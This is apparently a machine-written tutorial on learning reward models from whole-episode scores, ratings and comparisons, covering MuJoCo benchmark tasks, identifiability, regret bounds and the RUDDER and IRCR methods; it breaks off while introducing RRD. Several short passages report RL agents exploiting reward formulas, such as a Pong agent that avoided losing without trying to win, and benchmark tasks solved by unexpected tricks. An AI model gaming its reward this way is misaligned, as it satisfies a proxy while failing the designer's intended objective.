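# Learning rewards from whole-trajectory feedback and testing them against the true objective

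## Whole-trajectory feedback, learned rewards and the standard test tasks

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that collect as much reward as it can. In the textbook setting, the environment returns a reward, a single number, after every action. Many practical tasks come without such a number, and writing a formula for one is hard. People can often still judge a finished attempt by scoring it, grading it, marking it as a success or a failure, or saying that it went better than another attempt. These judgements are called trajectory-level feedback. Researchers use them to fit a function that assigns a reward to each step, then train the agent on those rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning.

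Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this method up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between short video clips. The developers of the language model InstructGPT later used the same method, fitting a reward function to people's rankings of answers and tuning the model to maximise it (Yu, Wan and colleagues, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Much of the research that tests the method still uses simulated robots that walk and run, because those tasks come with a reward formula that researchers can check the result against.

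### States, actions and returns

HalfCheetah, one of the standard test robots, is a flat, two-legged figure that runs inside the physics simulator MuJoCo. The state describes the robot at one instant. The Farama Foundation maintains the task, and its documentation page, *Half Cheetah*, lists 17 numbers in the state: eight positions and joint angles, and nine velocities. The action is what the agent chooses at that instant, here six torques between −1 and 1 on the thighs, shins and feet. The simulator then advances by 0.05 seconds and produces the next state. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state.

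One attempt at the task is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory, written τ. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time. A segment is a shorter stretch of a trajectory. The reward r(s, a) is the number that action a earns in state s, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

G(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

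The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; with γ = 1, the return is simply the sum of the rewards. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

A reward model r̂(s, a) is a learned function that takes the place of r. Yu and colleagues describe reward models as proxies for the desired objective. An agent that maximises the model's rewards should therefore do what the designer intended, but this needs to be tested.

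### Four kinds of label

A numerical score carries the most detail. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) study an agent that knows the states it visited and the actions it took, but receives only the sum of its rewards at the end of the episode. In general, nobody can recover the rewards for each of the 1,000 steps in a HalfCheetah run from their sum.

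A rating is a grade on a short fixed scale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses whole numbers from 1 to 10. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) allows any number of levels and argues that such grades are easier for people to give than exact scores. A success mark is the coarsest grade, 1 for success and 0 for failure. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that receive no other feedback.

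A comparison is a judgement of which of two trajectories or segments is better. Christiano and colleagues showed labellers pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. The labellers could choose either clip, declare a tie, or say they could not tell.

These works make different assumptions about what a label measures. Efroni and colleagues assume the score is a sum of step rewards, so each step has a correct reward and the task is to find it. Chatterji and colleagues, like Elahi and colleagues, let the label depend on features of the whole trajectory. For example, a judge might approve of a robot reaching the door only if it had picked up the key earlier, and a reward that depends only on the last state cannot express that.

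Labels can also cover less than an episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides each episode into segments and labels each segment at its end with either its total reward or a thumbs up or down. Other work combines several types of feedback. *MAVRL* (2026) tests learning rewards from ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and stop signals, separately and together.

Judging a whole run can be easier than assigning a reward to each step. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a robot that folds clothes. It is hard to know exactly what reward to give each movement of the arm, but anyone can check at the end whether the clothes are folded. Judging whole runs also takes less work. Efroni and colleagues point out that a person asked to score every state and action of a self-driving car might refuse, or take too long to be useful. In their second example, users who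 must rate each stage of an interface lose patience and start to rate it lower, so the repeated questions bias the ratings.

In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors needed three to five seconds for an average comparison, and the finished systems drew on human feedback for less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Clips also worked better than single frames, which would have required many more comparisons to get the same results. With very short clips, the labellers spent most of their time working out what was going on. Longer clips gave the learner more information per clip but less per frame.

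They preferred comparisons to scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Elahi and colleagues object that a preference usually carries less information than a score, and that people's preferences can be biased in ways that hide the true reward.

### The usual experiment

To find out whether a method recovers a good reward, researchers need a task where they already know the answer. The usual experiment has five moves:

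1. The experimenters take a task with a built-in reward, the true reward, and hide it from the learner.
2. They make labels from it. A simulated labeller, a program that stands in for a person, adds up the true reward of each trajectory or segment and issues a score, a rating or a comparison.
3. They fit a reward model to the labels.
4. They train a policy on the reward model alone.
5. They run the policy and add up the true reward it earns, usually beside a policy that trained on the true reward directly.

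Christiano and colleagues did this on eight simulated robot tasks, with a simulated labeller that always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. With 700 comparisons, their policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. With 1,400, they slightly outperformed those policies, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that tends to come just before high reward. The team then replaced the simulated labeller with people. Depending on the task, a human label was between half as useful as a simulated one and equally useful, except on one task, where it was more useful.

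A recent version by Metz and colleagues covers ten environments, including HalfCheetah. They collected 10,000 segments of 50 steps and computed each segment's discounted return. For ratings, they divided the range of returns into ten equal bins. For comparisons, they dropped pairs whose returns were within a tenth of the standard deviation of each other. They fitted reward models with a squared error for ratings and a logistic loss for comparisons, then used these models to train policies. Policies trained with some kinds of label matched the expert policies in three environments, but those for two other robots, Swimmer and Ant, performed much worse than policies trained on the true reward.

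Simulated labels made an experiment of this size practical and repeatable. But the set-up favoured the learner, because the segments came from saved checkpoints of expert policies trained on the true reward. The reward model's training data therefore included competent running from the start. In a new task with no reward formula, someone would first have to produce such behaviour another way.

### Online and offline learning

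In online learning the agent gathers new experience while it learns, whereas in offline learning it works only from a fixed dataset. Reward learning involves this choice twice, once for the labels and once for the policy. Christiano and colleagues worked online for both, sending new clips to the labellers as the policy improved. Metz and colleagues fitted their reward models to a fixed set of labelled segments, then let the policy explore the simulator. A fully offline study fixes the policy's data as well.

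Collecting all the labels at the start of training can do harm even when the policy is free to explore. Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected their comparisons this way. The policy moved on to situations that the labelled clips did not cover, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, and its rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly.

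Theoretical work on online learning usually measures success by regret, which is how much less true return the agent gets than the best policy would. Elahi and colleagues, for example, add up this difference over all the episodes the agent plays while learning.

### HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d

Three robots recur in these experiments. OpenAI's Gym library made them popular, and its successor Gymnasium now distributes them. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes the library as a common interface that lets researchers combine any training algorithm with any environment. All three robots move in a vertical plane and earn reward for moving to the right.

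The reward formulas use up to three terms. The first is forward speed, v, the distance covered in a step divided by the time the step takes. The second is a control cost, which subtracts a multiple of ‖a‖², the sum of the squared torques, to discourage violent movement. The third, which HalfCheetah lacks, is an alive bonus of 1 for every step on which the robot has not fallen.

| | HalfCheetah-v5 | Hopper-v5 | Walker2d-v5 |
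|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | two | one | two |
| Torques | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Reward per step | v − 0.1‖a‖² | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² |
| Largest possible control cost per step | 0.6 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Episode ends at a fall | no | yes | yes |
| Step limit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Simulated time at the limit | 50 seconds | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |

In the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the robot counts as fallen when its torso drops to a height of 0.7 or tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. It starts at a height of about 1.25. The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* allows more tilt, up to one radian (about 57 degrees), and requires the torso to stay between 0.8 and 2.0 in height.

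Interpreting a score on these tasks requires knowing the sizes of the reward terms. In Hopper and Walker2d, the control cost is so small that the return is roughly the number of steps survived plus the sum of the speeds at each step. Standing still for the full 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points in Hopper, where the Farama Foundation lists a reward threshold of 3,800, and nothing in HalfCheetah.

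### The DeepMind versions

DeepMind published a second family of tasks in *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), with its own versions of these robots. Gym's tasks were already the de facto benchmark for this kind of control, and DeepMind offered counterparts to all of them with a more uniform design. According to *dm_control* (2020), the reward in nearly every task lies between 0 and 1 per step, and every episode runs for 1,000 steps, even if the robot falls. Returns therefore lie between 0 and 1,000 on every benchmark task.

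The reward per step in DeepMind's Cheetah is v/10, clipped to between 0 and 1, where v is speed in metres per second. Running faster than 10 metres per second therefore adds no reward, and there is no penalty for large torques, whereas Gym's reward keeps rising with speed and includes a torque penalty. DeepMind's Hopper has a fourth torque, starts in a random pose, and has separate tasks for standing and hopping. Its Walker has tasks for standing, walking and running.

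These differences are large enough to change which algorithm looks best, so a result on "Hopper" means little unless the version is specified. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) ran several algorithms on both versions. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, solved Gym's Hopper but struggled with DeepMind's. Two algorithms that plan with a learned model of the robot's dynamics did at least as well as soft actor-critic on Gym's Hopper but earned no reward on DeepMind's.

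### Why the true reward is only a stand-in

The "true reward" is called true because of its role in the experiment. Its formula is one designer's attempt to write down the intended objective, which is what people want the robot to do. The weights show how much choice went into the formula. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) gives Hopper a control cost of 0.005‖a‖², five times the present figure, though the aim is still to hop forward. The Farama Foundation's guide to the current versions, *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, advises users with a new robot to set the control-cost weight to zero at first and raise it as needed. According to *dm_control*, DeepMind's designers found it "surprisingly easy" to write tasks that an agent can solve by an unexpected trick, and they kept revising theirs until the agents they tried no longer found any.

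When Christiano and colleagues used human labellers, the criteria people applied could not fully match the true reward. They removed the penalty on large torques from the Gym tasks because a person watching a video cannot see torque. Their written instructions for Hopper asked labellers to look first at how far the robot's centre moved to the right and to use its height to break ties, which is a sensible way to judge hopping but differs from the reward formula. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the instructions put standing upright first. Labels from people then produced higher true reward than labels computed from the true reward, apparently because an upright posture helped the robot learn to move.

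The same team also trained Hopper to do backflips using 900 comparisons, and HalfCheetah to move forward on one leg using 800. Each took less than an hour of labelling. Neither behaviour had a reward formula, so the team could not test the results against a true reward and offered videos of the robots as evidence instead.

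## What one label per episode can determine

One score is not enough to determine the reward of every step in an episode, but scores from many episodes sometimes are. Different episodes visit the same states in different proportions, so the differences between their scores can show each state's reward. Whether this works depends on how an episode's score relates to its steps and on which episodes the dataset contains.

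### Scores as sums of step rewards

The simplest link between a score and the steps behind it is the additivity assumption: the score of an episode is the sum of its step rewards, plus random noise that averages out to zero. For an episode of H steps (H is the horizon), the score is

y = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) + noise.

A learner that accepts this assumption looks for the reward model r̂ whose sums come closest to the scores. It minimises the squared error on the totals, added up over all episodes k:

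L(r̂) = Σₖ [ yₖ − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ) ]²

In a task with few states and actions, this is an ordinary linear regression. Efroni and colleagues show it by replacing each episode with its visit counts, d(s, a), the number of times the agent took action a in state s. The order of the steps drops out, and the total becomes Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all pairs of state and action. The counts are the inputs of the regression, the scores are the outputs, and the step rewards are the unknown coefficients. If D is a table with one row of counts per episode and y is the column of scores, the solution is

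r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ Dᵀy,

where λ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse defined and pulls the estimates towards zero.

Noise-free scores determine every step reward only if the columns of D are linearly independent, which requires at least as many different episodes as state-action pairs. With fewer episodes, the scores determine the returns of only those policies whose expected visit counts are a weighted sum of rows of D.

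HalfCheetah has continuous states, and an agent almost never visits the same one twice, so counting visits doesn't work. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead describe each state and action by a list of known features. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of those features, sum the features over the steps, and regress the scores on the totals. Neural networks work in much the same way, but learn their features.

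### A two-step example

Take a task with two states, A and B, and episodes of two steps. The reward depends only on the state, and the true values are r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 0.

Suppose the dataset contains the trajectory AA with a score of 2 and the trajectory AB with a score of 1. The first score gives 2r(A) = 2, so r(A) = 1. The second gives r(A) + r(B) = 1, so r(B) = 0, and the two episodes together determine both rewards.

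Now suppose the dataset contains only AB and BA, each with a score of 1. Both give the same equation, r(A) + r(B) = 1, so r(A) = ½ + c and r(B) = ½ − c fit both scores exactly for any c. A policy that runs AA then has a predicted return of 1 + 2c, which can be any number, and more copies of AB and BA would not narrow it down.

The regression formula still gives an answer, which for a very small λ is a reward of ½ for each state. The model then predicts a return of 1 for both AA and BB, when the true returns are 2 and 0, so it scores the best and worst policies the same. Yet its error is practically zero on the training data and on any held-out episodes of the same two kinds.

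### What comparisons leave open

A comparison depends only on the difference between two returns, so it gives less information than a pair of scores. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises the return of every n-step segment by nc, or by c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) with discounting, so the difference between any two such segments stays the same. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore cannot determine c, however many there are. In the two-state task, comparing AA with AB can show at most that r(A) − r(B) = 1, which fits rewards of 1 and 0, 0 and −1, or 101 and 100.

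If every episode has the same length, the constant changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it does not affect which policy is best. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work in that setting and treat the constant as harmless. It matters in tasks like Hopper, where an episode can end early because the robot falls. A positive constant rewards the robot for staying up, and a negative one rewards it for falling. Comparing segments of different lengths, n₁ and n₂, would help determine the constant, because a constant c changes the difference in their returns by c(n₁ − n₂).

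Comparisons can also leave the scale of the rewards undetermined, depending on how the labeller makes mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of preferring one segment is a logistic function of the difference in returns. A segment whose return is one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time, and one whose return is three points higher about 95%, so repeated labels on the same pair reveal the size of the gap. A labeller who never makes a mistake reveals only which segment is better, so doubling every reward would change none of the labels. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, noisy comparisons of this kind determine more about the reward than noise-free ones. In some environments, noise-free comparisons leave only the scale undetermined. In others,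 they are also consistent with any change to the step rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero.

When outcomes are random, knowing their order is not enough to determine which choice is better on average. An even chance of 0 or x has a higher expected return than a certain 1 only if x is more than 2, but the ranking 0 < 1 < x holds for any x above 1. The simulated labeller used by Christiano and colleagues never made a mistake, but it gave only information about order.

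### Potential-based shaping

Another ambiguity affects scores as well as comparisons. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping, which Skalse and colleagues credit to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. When the rewards are added up along a trajectory, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term is zero when an episode ends, because the definition sets Φ to zero in those states, and it shrinks to zero over an endless discounted trajectory, because γⁿ does. Either way the return changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the best.

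For example, suppose a robot must go from a room through a hall to an exit and earns 1 for reaching the exit. If the hall has a potential of ½, the room and the exit have a potential of 0, and γ = 1, the robot instead earns ½ for entering the hall and ½ for reaching the exit, and loses ½ for returning to the room. Every completed trip still earns a total of 1. Two reward models can therefore assign different rewards to every step of a trip and both represent the task correctly.

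Skalse and colleagues work out how much of this freedom each kind of label leaves. Exact total rewards for whole trajectories allow any shaping whose potential is zero in the starting states. Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole trajectories allow any shaping whose potential is the same in all starting states. Comparisons between fragments of every length, including a single step against an empty fragment, rule out shaping altogether, because fragments start and stop in states with different potentials. All three results assume unlimited labels on every possible trajectory and a labeller who behaves exactly as modelled. Even then, the labels don't constrain the reward for moves that the agent can never make.

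If no episode ever ends, the undetermined constant c is a special case of shaping, because giving every state the potential −c/(1 − γ) adds exactly c to the reward at each step. If some states end the episode, their potential has to be zero, so the shaping no longer adds c at every step, and the constant can change the best policy.

### Learning while exploring

An agent that collects its own data can resolve an ambiguity like the one left by AB and BA, as long as something directs it to an informative trajectory. Efroni and colleagues use a bonus to direct it. Before each episode, the agent fits the rewards by least squares, then picks the policy with the highest estimated return plus bonus. The bonus is larger for policies whose expected visit counts differ from those of past episodes. In the two-state task, after one run each of AB and BA, their formula with λ = H = 2 gives AA twice the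 bonus of AB. One run of AA then removes the ambiguity.

Finding the policy with the highest sum is computationally hard, so the same paper also analyses Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a reward function at random from a distribution centred on its current estimate and plans as if it were true. All the resulting bounds on regret grow with the square root of the number of episodes, K, so the bound on average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K, and halving it takes four times as many episodes.

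*Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brings the bound close to the best possible once K is large. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) studies a harder setting, in which an adversary can change the step losses between episodes. In the table, S is the number of states, M is the number of actions, and the bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

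| Work | Method or setting | Agent knows the dynamics | Regret after K episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | bonus | yes | SMH√K |
| Efroni and colleagues | Thompson sampling | yes | (SM)^(3/2) H√K |
| Efroni and colleagues | Thompson sampling | no | S² M^(3/2) H^(3/2) √K |
| Zhang and colleagues | tighter confidence region | no | √(SMH³K) |
| Lancewicki and Mansour | changing losses | yes | H²√(SMK) |

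With unknown dynamics, the newer bound is smaller by a factor of S^(3/2)M, which is 10,000 for a task with 100 states and 10 actions. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so an actual run may improve by much less.

Success labels need a different model, because a 0 or a 1 is not a sum of step rewards. Chatterji and colleagues assume that the chance of success is a logistic function of a weighted sum of known trajectory features. Their regret bound also grows with √K, but it contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the weights. Large weights make some trajectories almost certain to succeed or fail, and the agent learns little from labels that hardly vary. The best policy may also depend on what happened earlier in the episode. An agent that has done well so far should avoid risks, while one that has done badly may do better to take them, even if both are now in the same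 state.

For tasks too large to list every state, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can get within ε of the best return in on the order of C H³/ε² episodes, multiplied by a measure of how rich the candidate functions are. C, the coverability, is roughly the number of separate places the agent might have to look. The result extends to Bradley-Terry comparisons with an extra constant factor of 4e^(2β)/β², where β measures how reliably the labeller picks the better trajectory. This factor is about 30 for β = 1 and about 19 million for β = 10, because a labeller who nearly always picks the better trajectory reveals little about how much better it is. *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (Mao, Fan and colleagues) also proves square-root regret for comparisons with a broad range of function classes.

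The algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose chooses the reward model and the value estimates together, and they give an example of what can go wrong when the two are chosen separately. An agent takes one step with no real choice, then picks action 1 or action 2. The true rewards are 0.20 for the first step, then 0.20 for action 1 or 0.19 for action 2. An incorrect reward function gives 0 for the first step, then 0.38 for action 1 or 0.39 for action 2. Both functions predict a total of 0.39 for action 2. If the agent learns the incorrect function, it takes action 2 because that looks better. The total it receives, 0.39, matches its prediction, so it never tries action 1, which would have scored 0.40.

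The loss is only 0.01, but more data of the same kind will never remove it. In a problem this small, an agent that sometimes acted at random would soon overcome it. The example still matters for the usual experiment, which fits the reward first and then trains the policy, because a perfect fit to the scores gives the agent no reason to explore further.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An offline learner cannot try AA, so what it can learn depends on how well the dataset covers the policies it might choose. Coverage can be measured over whole trajectories or over single state-action pairs, and the two measures can differ enormously. In a 20-step task with one state and two actions per step, if the dataset's actions were chosen uniformly at random, any particular sequence of 20 actions appears in about one in a million runs, while any particular action at a given step appears in about half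 of them.

Researchers had expected labels on whole episodes to require coverage of whole sequences. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that coverage of individual states and actions is enough. They fit the reward by least squares on the totals, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With high probability, the error in the estimated return of a policy is then at most of order

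H^(3/2) √(C log N / n),

where n is the number of episodes and N the number of candidate reward functions. C is now the largest ratio between how often the policy and the dataset visit a state and action. In the 20-step task C is at most 2, whereas the ratio for whole sequences is 2²⁰, or about a million.

The random-choice dataset shows why this is possible. If two runs differ in a single action, their totals differ only by the effect of that action, so a model with the wrong difference between the two actions must get at least one total wrong. The dataset of AB and BA fails even this weaker condition. Both states appear at both steps, but no run stays in A, so C is infinite for a policy that runs AA.

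Jia and colleagues' method splits the data in half, fits a reward model to the episode totals in one half, and uses that model to fill in step rewards in the other. The second half can then be given to any offline algorithm. The extra data needed, compared with learning from true step rewards, grows only polynomially with the horizon. The analysis assumes that the true reward is among the candidate reward functions and, for this simple version, that the dataset covers every policy the algorithm might return.

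Ren and Xie calculate more exactly how much data is needed. Their algorithm needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best return, and some problems require H⁴/ε² whatever the algorithm. Doubling the horizon therefore takes 16 times the data. With a reward at every step, the corresponding lower bound is H³/ε², so doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight. Returns here can be as large as H, so a fixed ε becomes a stricter target as episodes get longer. If the acceptable loss doubles along with the horizon, four times the data is enough.

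The lower bound comes from a chain with one state per step and two actions, so neither exploration nor unknown dynamics makes the problem hard. The labels are very noisy. Each is either 0 or H and matches the true total only on average, with a standard deviation of up to H/2, whereas the sum of H independent step rewards between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most √H/2. Learning from a judge whose scores track the true total more closely could take less data than the bound suggests. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, Ren and Xie obtain the same leading dependence on the horizon, up to constants that depend on the comparison model.

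### When the cost becomes exponential

Suppose a trajectory scores 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. The label is then a product of step rewards instead of a sum, so one failure makes it 0 regardless of what happened in the other steps. Ren and Xie prove that the number of trajectories needed for an H-step task can then grow like 2^H, even with deterministic dynamics and a coverage ratio of at most 2. To bring the expected loss below 1/8, their bound requires about 262,000 trajectories for a 20-step task and about 275 billion for a 40-step task, with nearly all of them labeled 0.

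Additive scores can be just as uninformative if their parts cancel. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the agent has to find a hidden direction in d-dimensional space. The first reward rises as the agent's chosen direction gets closer to the hidden one, and the second falls by the same amount. The total is therefore 2/3 everywhere, except for a small bonus when the agent finds the hidden direction. With step rewards, the agent can use either reward to judge whether it is getting closer, and on the order of d²/ε² episodes are enough. With totals alone, it has to try directions one after another, and the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with d.

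None of this contradicts the more favourable results. In the hidden-direction task, the coverability C is the number of directions to search, so the upper bound of C H³/ε² is also exponential in d. The offline theorem of Jia and colleagues assumes a dataset that already includes the good choices often enough, and such a dataset would contain the winning direction and its higher score. The all-or-nothing task violates that theorem's additivity assumption. The success labels that Chatterji and colleagues study don't create the same difficulty, because every trajectory has some chance of success and partial progress raises that chance. If the weights in their model grew with the horizon, their bound could become exponential too.

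The powers of H also depend on the units. Chen and colleagues scale totals to lie between 0 and 1, whereas Ren and Xie let them reach H. On Ren and Xie's scale, H³/ε² becomes H⁵/ε², so the online bound is not the smaller of the two, although it first appears to be.

In all these results, the learner sees which states and actions produced the score. Without that information, it would have no visit counts to regress the score on. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Zhuo and colleagues that, in the worst case, regret grows exponentially with the horizon if an agent sees only its total score and not its own trajectory.

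### Labels for parts of an episode

Splitting an episode into segments and labelling each one is a middle ground between one label per episode and a reward at every step. Whether it helps depends on the type of label. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* showed that, in tasks with few states, using more segments reduces regret exponentially when each label is a thumbs up or down, but hardly at all when each label is the sum of the segment's rewards. Liu and colleagues later extended the result to large state spaces with known features.

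For thumbs up or down, their model makes the chance of approval a logistic function of the segment's total reward. With p equal segments and step rewards between −r_max and r_max, the upper and lower bounds on regret both contain the factor exp(H r_max / 2p). In an episode of 100 steps with r_max = 0.1, a single label for the best possible run is a thumbs up 99.995% of the time, and a slightly worse run gets almost exactly the same labels. If the episode is cut into five segments, each segment of the best run gets a thumbs up 88% of the time, so a small difference in reward changes the approval rate more. The exponential factor falls from about 148 to 2.7. The lower bound also contains √p, so adding segments eventually stops helping. In this example, the product of the two factors is smallest at ten segments.

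For sums, the regret is of order √(HK) times the number of features, however many segments there are. This is less surprising in the simple case where an agent stays in one state for 100 steps. Dividing the sum of its 100 noisy rewards by 100 gives the same estimate as averaging 100 separate readings. An agent that can choose its own trajectories can look for runs whose totals are informative in this way, while an offline learner has to use the runs it is given.

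Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode based on the states the agent had visited. For thumbs-up-or-down feedback, they found no substantial gain from this, and segments of equal length gave the best bound.

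## Fitting a reward to numerical episode scores

The simplest way to train on episode scores is to give the whole score as the reward at the last step and zero reward before it. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on such a reward, but it learns slowly. Most algorithms estimate Q-values, the returns an agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state. Temporal-difference methods update each Q-value from the estimate for the following step, so the effect of the final score moves back through the episode gradually. Monte Carlo methods use the score itself, which adds noise from every later step to the estimate.

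*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates a temporal-difference method needs to correct a wrong estimate grows exponentially with the reward's delay. Discounting adds to the problem. With the common setting γ = 0.99, a reward received at step 1,000 is worth about 1/23,000 of its undiscounted value at the first step.

Return decomposition avoids the delay by splitting the score into step rewards. The least-squares fit already described does this, but each use of a label requires evaluating the reward model at every step of the episode, which means 1,000 evaluations for one HalfCheetah score. Labels are also scarce, because a million steps of HalfCheetah produce only 1,000 scores, and many different step rewards are consistent with them.

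### RUDDER: paying for changes in the predicted score

RUDDER relies on return equivalence. Two tasks with the same states, actions and dynamics are return-equivalent if every policy has the same expected return in both. Return-equivalent tasks therefore have the same best policies. With γ = 1, moving reward between the steps of an episode always produces a return-equivalent task, because the total stays the same, as in the earlier example of the room, hall and exit. With γ below 1, moving reward can change the expected return, because a reward counts for more when it arrives earlier.

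Some ways of moving the reward make learning much faster than others. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if the expected future reward is zero after every step. The agent has then already received everything its action is expected to contribute, and it can learn Q-values by averaging immediate rewards. They prove that this happens exactly when the expected reward for step t is

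q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where q is the expected final score under the current policy. Each step earns the change in the expected score.

The agent doesn't know q, so RUDDER estimates the changes with an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next:

1. Store completed episodes with their scores.
2. Train the LSTM to predict the final score after every step, using only the steps so far.
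3. Reward each step with the new prediction minus the previous one.
4. At the end, pay the actual score minus the last prediction, so that the rewards add up to the score.
5. Train the policy on these rewards, collect more episodes and repeat.

Suppose a four-step episode scores 4 and the LSTM's predictions after each step are 1, 3, 3 and 3.8. The step rewards are 1, 2, 0 and 0.8, and the final correction is 0.2. The second step gets the largest reward because it raised the prediction the most, even if nothing visible happened until the end of the episode.

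A prediction can also rise through luck, when the agent lands in a good state that its action did little to bring about. With an optimal redistribution, this luck does not change how the actions rank on average. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the average reward for an action then equals its original Q-value minus an amount that depends only on the state, so the same amount is subtracted for every action available there.

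A harder problem is called explaining away. If a robot needs a key to open the last door, its final state shows whether it has the key. A network can then predict the score from the final state alone, and the step on which the robot picked up the key gets no credit. RUDDER therefore feeds the LSTM the differences between consecutive steps, so the key appears in the input only at the step where the robot picks it up. A feedforward network is a poor substitute for the LSTM because it makes a fresh prediction error at every step, and the differences between those errors become false rewards. The LSTM's errors tend to be similar from one step to the next, so they largely cancel.

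In one test task, only the first two of 20 moves matter. The best pair loses 50 points at once and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 at once and nothing later. RUDDER learned the better choice faster than temporal-difference methods and several forms of reward shaping, and its advantage grew exponentially with the delay. RUDDER was also added to PPO, a standard algorithm, and tested on 52 Atari games. The combination learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and finished with a higher score on 29. The largest gains came on games with long delays, such as Bowling, where RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball.

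The 29-to-23 split in final scores is a modest advantage, consistent with the limits that Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe. Training the LSTM takes extra time, very long sequences cause it trouble, and the method may not help when rewards are not delayed. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which still uses RUDDER as a baseline, adds that the LSTM learns statistical patterns that approximate the causes of a score without identifying them directly.

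RUDDER's reward also differs in kind from the true reward. HalfCheetah's true reward is high on every step of a fast run. An optimal redistribution gives a reward of about zero while the robot runs as well as expected, and a negative reward when it stumbles. The redistributed reward also changes as the policy improves, because the expected score changes. A poor step-by-step match with the true reward would therefore not show that RUDDER had failed.

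### IRCR: paying every step the average score

A much simpler method does without a return predictor. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, reward each state and action with the average score of all past episodes that contain it:

r̂(s, a) = average of the scores of episodes containing (s, a).

The method, IRCR, needs little new code. In a small task, the agent keeps a running average of episode scores for each state-action pair. In a continuous task, where pairs almost never repeat, the agent labels every stored step with the score of its episode and rescales that score when it trains the policy. Each average then includes only one episode, so the neural network that estimates Q-values has to average across similar steps.

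IRCR spreads credit evenly over an episode and relies on variety among episodes to separate good steps from bad ones. It can go wrong when good and bad steps often occur together. Suppose an agent first chooses A or B, then C or D. The true rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B, 3 for C and 0 for D. The dataset contains nine episodes of BC with a score of 3, one of BD with a score of 0, and ten of AD with a score of 1. IRCR gives A an average of 1 and B an average of 2.7, ranking B higher because it usually came before C. A least-squares fit correctly ranks A higher, because AD scores one point more than BD and the two differ only in the first step.

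More exploration would correct the averages. If the agent tried all four combinations equally often, A would average 2.5 and B 1.5. An online agent can collect those episodes, and IRCR's rewards change as they are added. IRCR is riskier with a fixed dataset because an offline learner can't collect more episodes.

### RRD: predicting the score from a sample of steps

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, start from the least-squares fit and make it cheaper. Their method, RRD, estimates an episode's total from K randomly chosen steps, in the way a pollster estimates a national total from a sample:

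1. Run the current policy for an episode and store the trajectory with its score, y.
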